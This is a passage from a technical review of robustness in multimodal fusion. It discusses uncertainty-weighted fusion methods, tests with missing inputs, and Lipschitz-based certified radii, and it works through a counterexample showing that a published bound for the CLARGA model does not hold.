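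Their first criticism is that older reliability scores respond at the wrong noise levels. They added noise of increasing strength to the video in CREMA-D and plotted the video's weight. One widely used score, based on the spread of a learned distribution over features, barely changed until the noise had a standard deviation of about 4. Above 10, when the picture was heavily corrupted, the video still had considerable weight.

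UDML learns to measure noise by adding a known amount:

1. For the first half of training, the model learns the task on clean data.
2. In the second half, the training procedure adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, with a strength σ drawn from a fixed list.
3. The encoder describes each input by a mean and a variance. A small network reads only the variance and predicts σ, and the squared error of this prediction trains it. The error does not change the encoder.
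4. At test time, the square of the predicted σ is the modality's uncertainty, written ρ.

Reading only the variance is meant to separate the noise from the content, so that the estimator carries over to other kinds of damage.

Wei and colleagues' second criticism concerns an effect they call dual suppression. Joint training already favours the easier modality, which in CREMA-D is audio. If the video is then also rated as uncertain, its weight falls again, and the already weak video signal almost disappears. According to them, this can make dynamic fusion perform worse than static fusion.

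To correct for it, UDML measures how much the prediction changes when each modality is dropped. Suppose the logits are (3, 0, 0) with both inputs, (0.6, 0, 0) without sound and (2.4, 0, 0) without video. Dropping the sound changes the logits by 2.4 and dropping the video changes them by 0.6. Scaled to add up to 2, the number of modalities, these become dependencies of α = 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for video, which are the values that Wei and colleagues observed on CREMA-D. The weights add up to 1 and satisfy

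w₁ / w₂ = (ρ₂ × α₂) / (ρ₁ × α₁)

If the two inputs are equally noisy, the video gets a weight of 0.8 and the sound 0.2. If the predicted noise is 2 for the video and 1 for the sound, ρ is 4 for the video and 1 for the sound, and the weights are equal. If the video's predicted noise rises to 5 and the sound's stays at 1, the video's weight falls to 0.14.

With equal noise, the formula gives the modalities equal influence, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6. Equal influence is right if the imbalance is a fault of training, but not if one modality carries more information. Xia and colleagues' results with better training methods show that the video in CREMA-D contains more information than joint training usually extracts. The case for equal influence is much weaker on sentiment data, where the words carry most of the signal.

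The formula could also be unstable on clean data. If the predicted noise is 0.1 for one clean input and 0.2 for another, their ρ values are 0.01 and 0.04, and the first gets four times the weight of the second before the correction for dependency. Adding a small constant to ρ would prevent this.

### Scores and drops

Wei and colleagues tested UDML with Gaussian noise on half of the samples. Their table of accuracies reads differently once the drop is worked out:

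| Dataset and method | Clean | Moderate noise | Strong noise | Drop, clean to strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, late fusion | 58.83 | 49.49 | 47.00 | 11.83 |
| CREMA-D, QMF | 66.92 | 58.03 | 54.21 | 12.71 |
| CREMA-D, UDML | 70.02 | 67.53 | 62.96 | 7.06 |
| MVSA-Single, late fusion | 76.88 | 63.46 | 55.16 | 21.72 |
| MVSA-Single, QMF | 78.07 | 73.85 | 61.28 | 16.79 |
| MVSA-Single, UDML | 80.79 | 77.87 | 63.62 | 17.17 |

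On CREMA-D, QMF was more accurate than late fusion at every noise level but no more robust. Both lost about a fifth of their clean accuracy, and QMF's lead shrank from 8 points to 7 as noise increased. Two later dynamic methods in the same table, EAU and LDDU, also lost about 12 points, while UDML lost 7.

On MVSA-Single, QMF reduced the drop from 21.72 to 16.79 points. UDML had the highest score under strong noise, but its drop was 0.38 points larger than QMF's. That difference is about two posts in a test set of 519, which is too small to favor either method. Under moderate noise, UDML lost 2.9 points and QMF lost 4.2.

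UDML's advantage on CREMA-D is large, but it comes only partly from the noise estimator. Under moderate noise, removing the estimator lowered accuracy from 67.53% to 64.60%, and removing the dependency correction lowered it to 64.10%. Both reduced versions still beat LDDU, the best older method, by about 4 points. One likely reason is that UDML was trained with Gaussian noise. If the second half of training also computes the task error on the noisy inputs, as the description suggests, the encoders would learn to cope with noise regardless of how the inputs were weighted. Training the older methods on the same noisy data would test this explanation.

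The estimator seems to matter more on MVSA-Single. Under moderate noise, the full UDML method scored 77.87%, while UDML without the estimator scored 74.56%, close to LDDU's 74.10%.

UDML also held up under salt noise, which it had not trained on, scoring 64.48% on CREMA-D at the strong level. But salt noise, like Gaussian noise, scatters errors across an input, so this is a mild test of generalisation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that examples of rare classes may look uncertain because the model has seen few of them, and UDML would then give good inputs less weight.

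### When the input is missing altogether

In their July 2026 study, Kim and Riggan used their zeroing test to check whether a reliability weight protects a model against a missing input. They paired three different video encoders with the same sound encoder. These are agreement scores for valence and arousal (1 is perfect), averaged over ten training runs, with only the video left:

| Video encoder | No gating | Energy gating | Quality-based dropout | Learned gate and quality-based dropout |
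|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViViT | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.282 | 0.284 |
| VideoMAE | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.350 | 0.356 |
| I3D | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.159 | 0.188 |

Energy gating alone gave no protection. With only the sound left, it matched the ungated model again, at 0.010, 0.021 and 0.021 for the three encoders. A gate multiplies a modality's features, so it has no effect when those features are zero. The other modality's gate doesn't change in response to the loss either, because it depends only on that modality's own features.

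Kim and Riggan modified QMF's score. Estimating valence and arousal is a regression task with no class logits, so they used the length of the feature vector as the "energy" instead. They also left out QMF's training penalty. The result is strong evidence against using feature length as a measure of reliability, but weaker evidence about QMF on classification, where the logits for a blank input can take any value.

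The gains came mainly from dropout. Kim and Riggan drop a modality with probability 0.4 − 0.35 × q, where q is its gate value, so an input rated 0.9 is dropped 8.5% of the time during training and one rated 0.2 is dropped 33% of the time. Adding the learned gate to this dropout improved scores by 0.002, 0.006 and 0.029 when the sound was missing. They didn't test the learned gate without dropout, so the experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that learned gating helps where energy gating doesn't. Even with both, the ViViT model scored 0.032 on sound alone.

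Meng and Wei extended UDML's noise estimator to missing inputs. They also kept the trained design and set every weight to 1, a control that most of this literature omits. They hid part of the sound and part of the video in CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of everyday actions. Learned weights beat uniform ones in nine of ten settings, by 0.03 to 4.95 points, though rarely by more than 4. The exception was CREMA-D with 30% of the sound and 70% of the video hidden, where uniform weights scored 63.68% and learned weights 62.93%.

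In a harder test, Meng and Wei trained on hidden patches and tested on Gaussian noise, a kind of damage the model had not seen in training. The estimates still rose with the amount of damage, with rank correlations above 0.95 for each modality. But weights depend on comparing one modality's estimate with another's, and a correlation within each modality doesn't show that the two estimates are on the same scale. On CREMA-D with heavy noise in the sound and light noise in the video, the fused model scored 36.36%. With the same light noise in the video and no sound at all, it scored 62.36%, 26 points higher.

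## Deriving a Lipschitz bound for a fused model

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a single prediction can move when an input such as audio becomes noisy, whereas the theorems behind QMF and its successors bound only the average loss over many examples. The derivation starts with a constant for each layer, combines the constants along each modality's branch, and then combines the branches. Dividing the margin by the result gives a certified radius.

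### Layers and chains

A linear layer computes f(x) = Wx + b. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so f(x) − f(x′) = W(x − x′), and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, which equals its largest singular value. The layer that turned (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.1) in an earlier example has a spectral norm of 3.

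For large matrices, engineers usually estimate the spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector of length 1, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescale it to length 1 and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. In the example, starting from (0.71, 0.71) gives a first estimate of 2.12 and a second of 3.00. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly below the spectral norm, which is not a proven bound.

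A convolution is also linear, but its Lipschitz constant is the norm of the whole operation, not of its kernel. For example, a filter that adds three neighbouring values has the kernel (1, 1, 1), whose Euclidean norm is about 1.73, but it triples a constant signal.

Between linear layers, networks apply simple nonlinear functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. These have constants of at most 1, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note. Constants multiply along a chain, because if h feeds into g, then

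‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_h ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant of a plain network with these activations is therefore at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × …, the product of its layers' spectral norms. In *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, Altinses and Schwung (2026) start from this product to analyze networks that repair faulty camera and sensor data from robots.

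The product is often far too large because it assumes that every layer's input points in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose the layer above feeds into one that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 3. The product of the norms is 9, but the two layers together multiply every vector by 0.3.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits a network's Lipschitz constant instead of measuring it afterwards. The version Kim and colleagues describe multiplies a weight matrix W by c/‖W‖ whenever its norm exceeds a set limit c. With c = 1, the example layer's factors of 3 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.033. Ten such layers in sequence then have a constant of at most 1, however training changes the weights. Engineers apply the rescaling throughout training because rescaling a finished network can change its predictions.

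The drawback in the example is that the layer's weak direction shrinks by the same factor as its strong one, even though the weak direction was not a problem.

A smaller Lipschitz constant is not an improvement in itself. Multiplying all of a model's final scores by 0.1 reduces the constant and every margin to a tenth, so the predictions and certified radii stay the same. Comparing two models' constants is therefore meaningless without their margins.

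### Residual steps, layer normalisation and attention

Transformers contain three components whose Lipschitz constants are easy to get wrong. The simplest is the residual step, x + f(x). If f has constant L, the step has a constant of at most 1 + L. With L = 1, the step can double distances, as it does when f(x) = x, and twelve such steps give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. With L = 0.1, the bound for twelve steps is about 3.1.

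Kim and colleagues use residual branches with constants below 1 to make each step invertible, so the input can be computed from the output. The step can still expand distances, by a factor of up to 1.9 if the branch has constant 0.9. Averaging, as in ½x + ½f(x), keeps the step's constant at or below 1 when f has constant 1.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, usually with a small number ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero. It then applies a learned scale and shift. Its outputs have limited length, but its Lipschitz constant can still be far above 1. With ε = 0.00001, a scale of 1 and no shift, it maps (0.01, −0.01) to (0.953, −0.953) and (−0.01, 0.01) to (−0.953, 0.953). The inputs are 0.028 apart and the outputs are 2.70 apart, about 95 times as far.

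The slope is steepest when all entries are equal, where it reaches 1/√ε, or about 316. The zero vector is one such input, so faint noise on a zero-filled embedding can grow by a factor of more than 300. If ε is zero, there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

Dot-product attention is even harder to bound. Self-attention compares the items of one sequence with each other, and the dot-product version computes each score by taking the dot product of two vectors. Softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but a small change in the weights changes the average a lot when the items being averaged are far apart.

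Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite constant on unbounded inputs. A sequence of three numbers, s, t and −t, shows why. When s = 0, all three scores for the first item are zero, the weights are equal, and the output is 0. Moving s slightly away from zero shifts weight from one of the distant numbers to the other. The output then changes at the rate

(1 + 2t²) / 3

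which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. No single constant covers every t. Adding bias terms does not help, as Kim and colleagues also showed. The same thing happens in cross-attention when a small change in the audio shifts weight between widely separated video features.

The proposed remedy, L2 attention, computes scores from the squared distance between items and must use the same matrix for queries and keys. Its Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs, but the bound derived for it grows roughly as √N log N for a sequence of N items.

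Limiting the size of the inputs also gives ordinary attention a finite Lipschitz constant. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) proved that this constant is at most the square root of the sequence length times a factor that depends on the weights and the size limit. They also found inputs that reach this growth at moderate lengths. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root. Going from 16 to 256 items therefore roughly doubled the constant on ordinary text, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case, in which the constant can quadruple.

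In practice, normalisation layers enforce the size limit, so their Lipschitz constants belong in the chain too. Castin and colleagues suggest a shortcut for RMSNorm, a normalisation that only rescales each vector's length. They treat it as scaling every vector to length 1, followed by attention with modified weights, and apply their bound to the attention. But the scaling can expand distances. It moves (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 100 times further apart. The shortcut therefore covers attention on vectors that already have length 1, but not the two operations together.

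### Combining the branches

In late fusion with fixed weights, the fused score is w_a f_a + w_v f_v, where a stands for audio and v for video. If the audio changes by δ_a and the video by δ_v, the score changes by at most

w_a L_a ‖δ_a‖ + w_v L_v ‖δ_v‖

With branch constants of 2 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5, the two coefficients are 1 and 0.25. The length of the combined change is √(‖δ_a‖² + ‖δ_v‖²), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a single constant of √(1² + 0.25²) ≈ 1.03 for the pair of inputs. Adding the coefficients gives 1.25, which is a valid but looser bound. The sum is the right rule when both branches read the same input, for example when two networks process the same video.

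With concatenation, the squared lengths of the changes in the two embeddings add up, so the combined embedding has a constant equal to the larger of the two encoders' constants, here 2. The classifier then multiplies this constant by its spectral norm.

This derivation holds only if the branches do not exchange information before fusion. If cross-attention connects them, a change in the audio also changes the video branch's output, so the bound needs another constant.

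### From the bound to a radius

The certified radius in the opening section divided the margin by L√2, where L was the constant of the whole vector of class scores. Bounding the margin directly removes the √2. Let m_a be the audio branch's score for the predicted class minus its score for the fused model's runner-up, and let m_v be the same difference in the video branch. With m_a = 2.0, m_v = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, the fused margin is 1.2. If m_a has constant 2 and m_v has constant 0.5, the margin falls by at most

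‖δ_a‖ + 0.25 ‖δ_v‖

and the prediction cannot change while this is below 1.2. The radius is 1.2 / 1 = 1.2 if only the audio changes, 1.2 / 0.25 = 4.8 if only the video changes, and 1.2 / 1.03 = 1.16 if both may change. The joint radius is the smallest because a disturbance can spread itself over both inputs. An audio change of 1.13 and a video change of 0.28 together use up the whole margin.

In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove this formula for late fusion of two modalities. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, had already proved a version for concatenated embeddings followed by a linear classifier. In their version, a modality's weight is the length of the difference between the classifier's vectors for the two classes, and the branch margin is the embedding's distance from the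 boundary between those classes. An appendix extends the bound to branches that interact, using one constant for the effect of each input on each branch.

Yang and colleagues use the single-modality radii to explain why, in their experiments, attacks on one modality do more damage than attacks on the other. The radii for audio and video have the same numerator, so the input with the larger product of weight and constant is always easier to attack. Joint training tends to give a large weight to the modality the model learns fastest, even if that modality is fragile. On Kinetics-Sounds, their jointly trained model was 64.3% accurate on clean clips. A one-step attack of length 1, which moves the input in the direction that most increases the error, reduced this to 61.6% when applied to the video and 14.3% when applied to the audio.

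Both theorems use only the class "closest" to the correct one, which Yang and colleagues call the runner-up in their appendix and Gong and colleagues define as the most probable wrong class. But another class can have a smaller radius if its Lipschitz constant is larger. Suppose the runner-up trails by 1.2 and the margin against it has constant 1, which gives a radius of 1.2. If a third class trails by 1.5 with a constant of 2, its radius is only 0.75. When the constants depend on the class, a certificate has to compute the radius against every wrong class and keep the smallest.

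### Dynamic weights shrink the radius

So far the weights have stayed fixed while the inputs changed. If the model computes the audio weight w from the inputs, the fused margin is w·m_a + (1 − w)·m_v, and a change in the audio moves both w and m_a. Writing w′ and m_a′ for the new values, the change in the margin is exactly

w′ (m_a′ − m_a) + (w′ − w)(m_a − m_v)

The first term is the one from static fusion. The second is the extra term from the product rule, and it multiplies the movement of the weight by the disagreement between the branches. If the weight has constant L_w, the margin's constant for audio is at most

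(largest possible w) × 2 + (largest possible |m_a − m_v|) × L_w

Suppose the weight can reach 1, the branch margins never differ by more than 4, and L_w = 0.5. The audio constant becomes 1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, and the radius falls from 1.2 to 0.3. If the weight is equally sensitive to the video, the video constant is 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5.

| Input that may change | Radius, static weights | Radius, dynamic weights |
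|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Video only | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| Both | 1.16 | 0.25 |

The bound weakens most for the video input, although the video branch is as smooth as before, because a small change in the picture can now shift weight towards or away from the audio.

Some of this loss comes from loose bounds. Only the gap at the clean input enters the formula, and that gap is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Using 1.6 instead of 4 lowers the audio constant to 2.8 and raises the radius to 0.43. The weight also starts at 0.5 and can't jump to 1 after a tiny change. If it stays below 0.5 + 0.5‖δ_a‖, the margin falls by at most 1.8‖δ_a‖ + ‖δ_a‖², and the radius is 0.52, still less than half the static radius.

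The bound covers the worst case, so it treats every shift in a dynamic weight as harmful. Lowering the audio weight when the audio gets noisy may well improve accuracy on average, which is the subject of QMF's covariance theorem, but that improvement does not lower the bound.

The weight's Lipschitz constant, L_w, also follows from the chain rule. With two modalities, a softmax weight equals the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, and the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. An audio score with constant 2 therefore gives L_w = 0.5. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1, which pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1, raises this to 5. A weight built from a ratio of predicted noise levels, like UDML's, has no finite constant as a function of those levels, because when both are close to zero, a tiny change in them can shift the weight from one modality to the other.

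Gong and colleagues' proof uses the same weights before and after the perturbation, so it covers only static fusion. But their definition of late fusion allows the weights to vary between examples, and they apply their method to QMF and Predictive Dynamic Fusion, which both compute weights from the input. In the worked example, using their formula with dynamic weights would certify a joint radius of 1.16, but the derivation above supports only 0.25.

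### Training for a larger radius

The formula suggests two ways to increase the radius, which are to widen the branch margins and to rebalance the weights. Yang and colleagues' training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), does both. It gives each modality a classifier whose class vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that the modality's weight for each class becomes a separate number. Training then has two steps:

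1. Train the whole network with the usual loss, plus a penalty that widens the margin of the weaker modality.
2. Freeze the encoders and class vectors, and adjust only the weights to maximise the radius formula.

The worked example shows how the second step can help. Lowering the audio weight from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the margin from 1.2 to 0.8, but it also cuts the joint constant from 1.03 to 0.625, so the radius rises from 1.16 to 1.28. The fused model becomes less confident, but the bound guarantees its prediction against larger perturbations.

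Yang and colleagues tested the method with PGD, an attack that takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error. These are accuracies (%) when the attack could change both inputs by a total length of 0.5:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
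| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

Adversarial training, which trains on attacked examples and provides no certificate, beat CRMT on all three datasets. Adding CRMT to adversarial training improved results by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds and by about half a point on the other two.

CRMT also helped on Kinetics-Sounds when a whole input was missing. Accuracy without audio rose from 23.0% to 59.1%, and accuracy without video from 48.0% to 56.0%. Most of the gain probably comes from the first training step, which makes each encoder learn the task by itself. Yang and colleagues found that the second step alone brought only a marginal improvement, since rebalancing the weights does little for a badly trained encoder. On the photos and texts of Food-101, accuracy without text rose only from 5.0% to 7.6%.

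Gong and colleagues widen the margins in another way, with a method called Multimodal Negative Learning. The stronger modality teaches the weaker one which classes to rule out, but not which class to choose. For each example, the teacher is the modality with both the higher probability for the correct class and the wider margin. If neither modality has both, that example has no teacher.

The method helped static late fusion most. With Gaussian noise on half of the inputs, gains ranged from 1.0 to 10.6 points across four datasets and three noise levels, including no noise. With Predictive Dynamic Fusion, they ranged from −0.3 to 2.4 points. Gong and colleagues think the gains differ because dynamic fusion gives less weight to the weaker modality, which is the one their method improves.

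Higher accuracy did not always mean greater robustness. On CREMA-D, strong noise lowered the accuracy of late fusion from 68.04% to 52.39%, a drop of 15.7 points. With Multimodal Negative Learning, accuracy fell from 73.71% to 57.26%, a drop of 16.5 points. On the MVSA sentiment posts, Multimodal Negative Learning reduced the drop from 21.7 points to 16.5.

Gong and colleagues also state as a corollary that wider margins make a fused model more robust. This holds only if the Lipschitz constants stay the same, and training can widen a margin by scaling up the scores, which raises the constants by the same factor. Their plots show the weaker modality's margin growing after a softmax. The softmax limits the effect of scaling, but the encoders could still have become steeper.

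### Where the constants come from

The quality of a radius depends on the constants in it, which are hard to obtain for a deep encoder. Yang and colleagues call the margin's constant computationally demanding and give no procedure for computing it. Their main results are accuracies under attack, which don't rule out stronger attacks.

*SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports numerical radii. SAGG is a training method for data in which some examples have a damaged input. It discards an example if the length of any modality's embedding is more than two standard deviations from a running average. The proofs about training assume that the clean examples are identified perfectly, but the method can only estimate which examples are clean.

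Their radius applies to any model with separate encoders and a linear classifier, however it was trained. Each modality's constant Lᵘ is its encoder's constant multiplied by the spectral norm of its part of the classifier. The total change that the model can withstand is

margin / (2 √(L₁² + L₂² + …))

or margin / (2Lᵘ) if only one modality changes. The same constants apply to every class, so this version avoids the problem with rival classes. The factor 2 is larger than necessary. It comes from letting two scores each move by the full amount in opposite directions, and √2 is enough for a linear classifier, which would make every radius 41% larger.

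They estimated the encoders' Lipschitz constants on Kinetics-Sounds and compared SAGG with plain concatenation and with GMML, an earlier method that balances the modalities during training. The radius here is the change the model can withstand in each input simultaneously.

| Measure | Concatenation | GMML | SAGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.185 |
| Mean margin | 1.82 | 2.41 | 2.67 |
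| Audio constant | 8.74 | 6.52 | 4.83 |
| Video constant | 6.31 | 5.18 | 4.26 |

SAGG's radius is 47% larger than GMML's, mostly because the estimated constants are smaller. The margin is only 11% wider.

These radii are not certified, though Zhang and Zhang call them that. The constants are estimates, not proven upper bounds, because they come from power iteration on the encoders' derivatives at particular inputs. If an encoder's true constant were ten times the estimate, the correct radius would be roughly a tenth of the reported one. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms would give a proven bound, but it can be very large, since eighteen layers with a norm of 2 each give a constant of 262,144.

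The radii are also tiny compared with the noise in the same paper's experiments. Gaussian noise with a variance of 2 moves an input of 10,000 numbers by a distance of about 141. SAGG's accuracy under such noise (76.4% with half of the videos noisy, against 74.0% for GMML) must therefore come from something the radius doesn't measure. The comparison also looks a little unreliable, because on UCF-101 plain concatenation scored higher with noise in half of the colour images (78.1%) than without any (74.0%).

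Altinses and Schwung's 2026 system has a similar gap between theorem and measurement. It compresses camera and sensor data into embeddings, then a detector flags faults and a corrector repairs the embeddings. They want the detector to be sensitive and the corrector insensitive, so they regulate the two separately. On simulated robot data, the test reconstruction error was 0.523, compared with 0.835 for the best competing method. The estimated Lipschitz constants were above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector.

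The second number can hardly describe the whole corrector. A corrector that leaves clean embeddings unchanged must have a constant of at least 1, because it preserves the distances between them. With a constant of 0.01, it would shrink the distance between any two embeddings to at most 1% of its original size. The estimate may refer to one layer, or to something else the paper doesn't specify.

They also present clipping as a way to bound sensitivity. Their algorithm clips the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which limits how far the weights move in one training step. This does not limit how strongly the trained network reacts to changes in its input.

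Their theorem about noisy inputs has a subtler problem. It bounds the change in the output by

L‖δ‖ + ½ L_J ‖δ‖²

where L_J limits how quickly the network's slope changes, and they conclude that noise increases the network's Lipschitz constant. But if L is the global constant, it already covers noisy inputs and the second term adds nothing. The formula is useful when L is the slope at the clean input. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the slope is 2 and L_J is 2, so a change of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is exactly how far the output moves.

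In the earlier paper *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders*, Altinses and Schwung (2025) use "Lipschitz constant" for a different quantity, a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. This limit matters for choosing a learning rate and keeping training stable. They derive it for fusion by summation and by concatenation, and they propose a regularised form of attention that they report converges faster and more consistently than the alternatives. None of these results yields a radius. For example, the function f(x) = 1000x has a gradient that never changes, so its constant in this sense is zero, yet it magnifies every disturbance a thousandfold.

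## Checking a published bound: the case of CLARGA

The certified radii discussed so far were much too small to cover the loss of a whole input. CLARGA, Patapati's fusion model from the opening section, comes with a bound for that case, but the bound does not hold for the model as Patapati describes it. A valid bound would let an engineer calculate, before deployment, the most damage a dead camera could do. Small vectors are enough to show why this one fails.

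### How the model fuses its inputs

Patapati presented CLARGA at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference, under the title *Adaptive Residual Graph Attention for Contrastive Multimodal Representation Learning*. The model treats each modality as a node in a graph, and the nodes exchange information before fusion:

1. An encoder for each modality produces an embedding of 256 numbers. A single learned vector, the mask, replaces the embedding of any missing modality.
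2. Each node scores every other node by a dot product computed from the two embeddings. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, written α. A node never attends to itself.
3. Each node receives a message, which is the α-weighted average of the other nodes' embeddings. A linear layer combines the message with the node's own embedding, a residual step adds the result to that embedding, and layer normalisation follows. The model does this three times.
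4. A learned query vector scores each final embedding. Softmax turns these scores into fusion weights, written β, and the fused vector z is the β-weighted sum of the embeddings.

A small prediction head then turns z into class scores. During training, a contrastive loss also pulls each modality's embedding towards the fused vector of the same example and pushes it away from the fused vectors of other examples.

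Patapati compared CLARGA with four other fusion methods on six datasets with between 2 and 100 modalities. CLARGA had the highest or joint highest accuracy on each. For example, it classified 83% of phone app screens correctly, against 80% for the best of the other four.

### The proposition and its proof

Proposition 2 concerns an example that loses modality k, so that the mask replaces its embedding:

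‖z_full − z_masked‖ ≤ L · β_k · ‖x_k‖

Here L is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every encoder, β_k is the lost modality's fusion weight, and x_k is the missing raw input. With L = 1, a weight of 0.2 and an input of length 10, the fused vector could move by at most 2. If the prediction head has Lipschitz constant K, the class scores change by at most K times as much as the fused vector.

The full proof is in the paper's supplement, *Multimodal Graph Representation Learning over Arbitrary Sets of Modalities*. It has five steps:

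1. Choose a reference input, such as all zeros, and suppose that the mask equals the encoder's output for it.
2. By the definition of L, the lost embedding and the mask differ by at most L‖x_k‖.
3. No graph layer increases a difference, so after three layers this one is still at most L‖x_k‖.
4. Only modality k's term in the weighted sum differs between the two passes, so z changes by at most β_k times that difference.
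5. The head multiplies the change by at most K.

The supplement adds a condition to the main paper's proposition, requiring every weight matrix in the attention and projection layers to have a spectral norm of at most 1. Patapati's description of the model includes no such limit. Steps 1, 3 and 4 fail even with it.

### One mask for all modalities

Step 1 assumes that the mask equals an encoder's output for an empty input. But CLARGA has one mask for all its modalities, and training adjusts it freely. The assumption therefore holds only if the image encoder's output for a blank picture, the audio encoder's output for silence and the text encoder's output for an empty text are the same 256 numbers, which training does not enforce.

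The proposition fails when an encoder's output is constant. Suppose the audio encoder outputs (3, 4) for every recording. Then L = 0, and the proposition implies that losing the audio cannot move the fused vector. But if the mask (0, 0) replaces the encoder's output and audio has a fixed weight of 0.5, the fused vector moves by 2.5.

This error is easy to repair. The distance between the lost embedding and the mask is at most

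L‖x_k‖ + ‖f_k(0) − h_mask‖

where f_k(0) is the encoder's output for zeros and h_mask is the mask. The added term is a single number per modality, and anyone with the trained model can measure it by running each encoder once.

Step 2 works only if the reference input is zero. If it were (5, 0) and the lost input were (1, 0), the two would be 4 apart, but the length of the lost input is only 1. For text, it isn't clear what a zero input is, because the input is a list of words. Patapati's model for detecting depression reads interview transcripts with a BERT-type encoder, and Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only if its inputs are bounded. A value of L for such an encoder therefore means little without the range of inputs it covers.

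### Fusion weights that change

Step 4 uses the same attention weights before and after the loss. A footnote in the supplement justifies this because the disturbance applies only to the inputs, but CLARGA computes its weights from those inputs.

The fusion step alone is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the audio encoder passes its input through unchanged, so L = 1, and the mask is (0, 0), this encoder's output for silence. The query vector is (0, 1), so an embedding's score is its second coordinate. All the proposition's assumptions then hold, including the one about the mask.

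| | Audio present | Audio replaced by the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Audio embedding | (0, 2.2) | (0, 0) |
| Video embedding | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Scores for audio and video | 2.2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Fusion weights | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Fused vector | (1.00, 1.98) | (5.00, 0) |

The fused vector moves by √(4.00² + 1.98²) = 4.47. This is more than twice the bound of 1 × 0.90 × 2.2 = 1.98, so the proposition is false here.

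The change splits into a fixed-weight part and a moving-weight part, as in the previous section. With β for the audio weight before the loss and β′ for the weight after it, it is exactly

β(h_audio − h_mask) + (β − β′)(h_mask − h_video)

which comes to (0, 1.98) plus (−4.00, 0). The proof covers the 1.98 and leaves out the 4.00, which comes from weight moving to a very different video embedding. No larger constant can fix this. If the video embedding were (100, 0), the fused vector would move by 40.07 and the bound would still be 1.98.

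Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most ½ under all the usual norms, so softmax does not cause the problem. In the example, the scores change by 2.2 and the pair of weights by only 0.57, but one of those weights multiplies an embedding of length 10.

Dasoulas and colleagues had published the missing term in 2021, for attention with a learned query like the one in CLARGA's fusion step. Their bound on the slope of an attention layer has a part for fixed weights and a part for moving weights, and the second part is

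√2 × (length of the longest input) × (slope of the scores)

In the example this is 14.1, and the fixed-weight part is at most 1. The resulting constant of 15.1 bounds the movement by about 33, which is correct but seven times too large.

They also proposed a remedy that divides every score by the length of the query vector times the length of the longest input. In the example, the audio score drops from 2.2 to 0.22 and the audio weight from 0.90 to 0.55. Losing the audio then moves the fused vector by 1.34 instead of 4.47, and the layer has a proven Lipschitz constant of 4.75 for one output and two inputs, whatever their size. However, this limits how strongly the model can favour a good input over a bad one. Every score now lies between −1 and 1, so with two inputs the weights can be no further apart than 0.88 and 0.12.

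Fusion can also be bounded when its weights depend on the inputs but don't come from a softmax. In the autoencoder paper discussed in the previous section, Altinses and Schwung multiply each embedding by its average similarity to the other embeddings and concatenate the results. The similarity of two embeddings is the dot product of their projections. They prove a Lipschitz constant of at most 4M²R², where M is the largest spectral norm among the projection matrices and R is the greatest length an embedding can have. With M = 1, the bound is 4 for R = 1 and 1,024 for R = 16, the length of a typical normalised embedding in CLARGA. The theorem is sound because it accounts for changes in the weights, but it is useful only for short embeddings.

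CLARGA cannot freeze its weights when an input is missing, because it would have to use the values they take with every input present, and computing those values requires the missing input.

### Messages between the modalities

Step 4 also relies on the other modalities' embeddings staying the same. But in CLARGA, the embeddings have gone through three rounds of message passing by then, so losing one input changes all of them.

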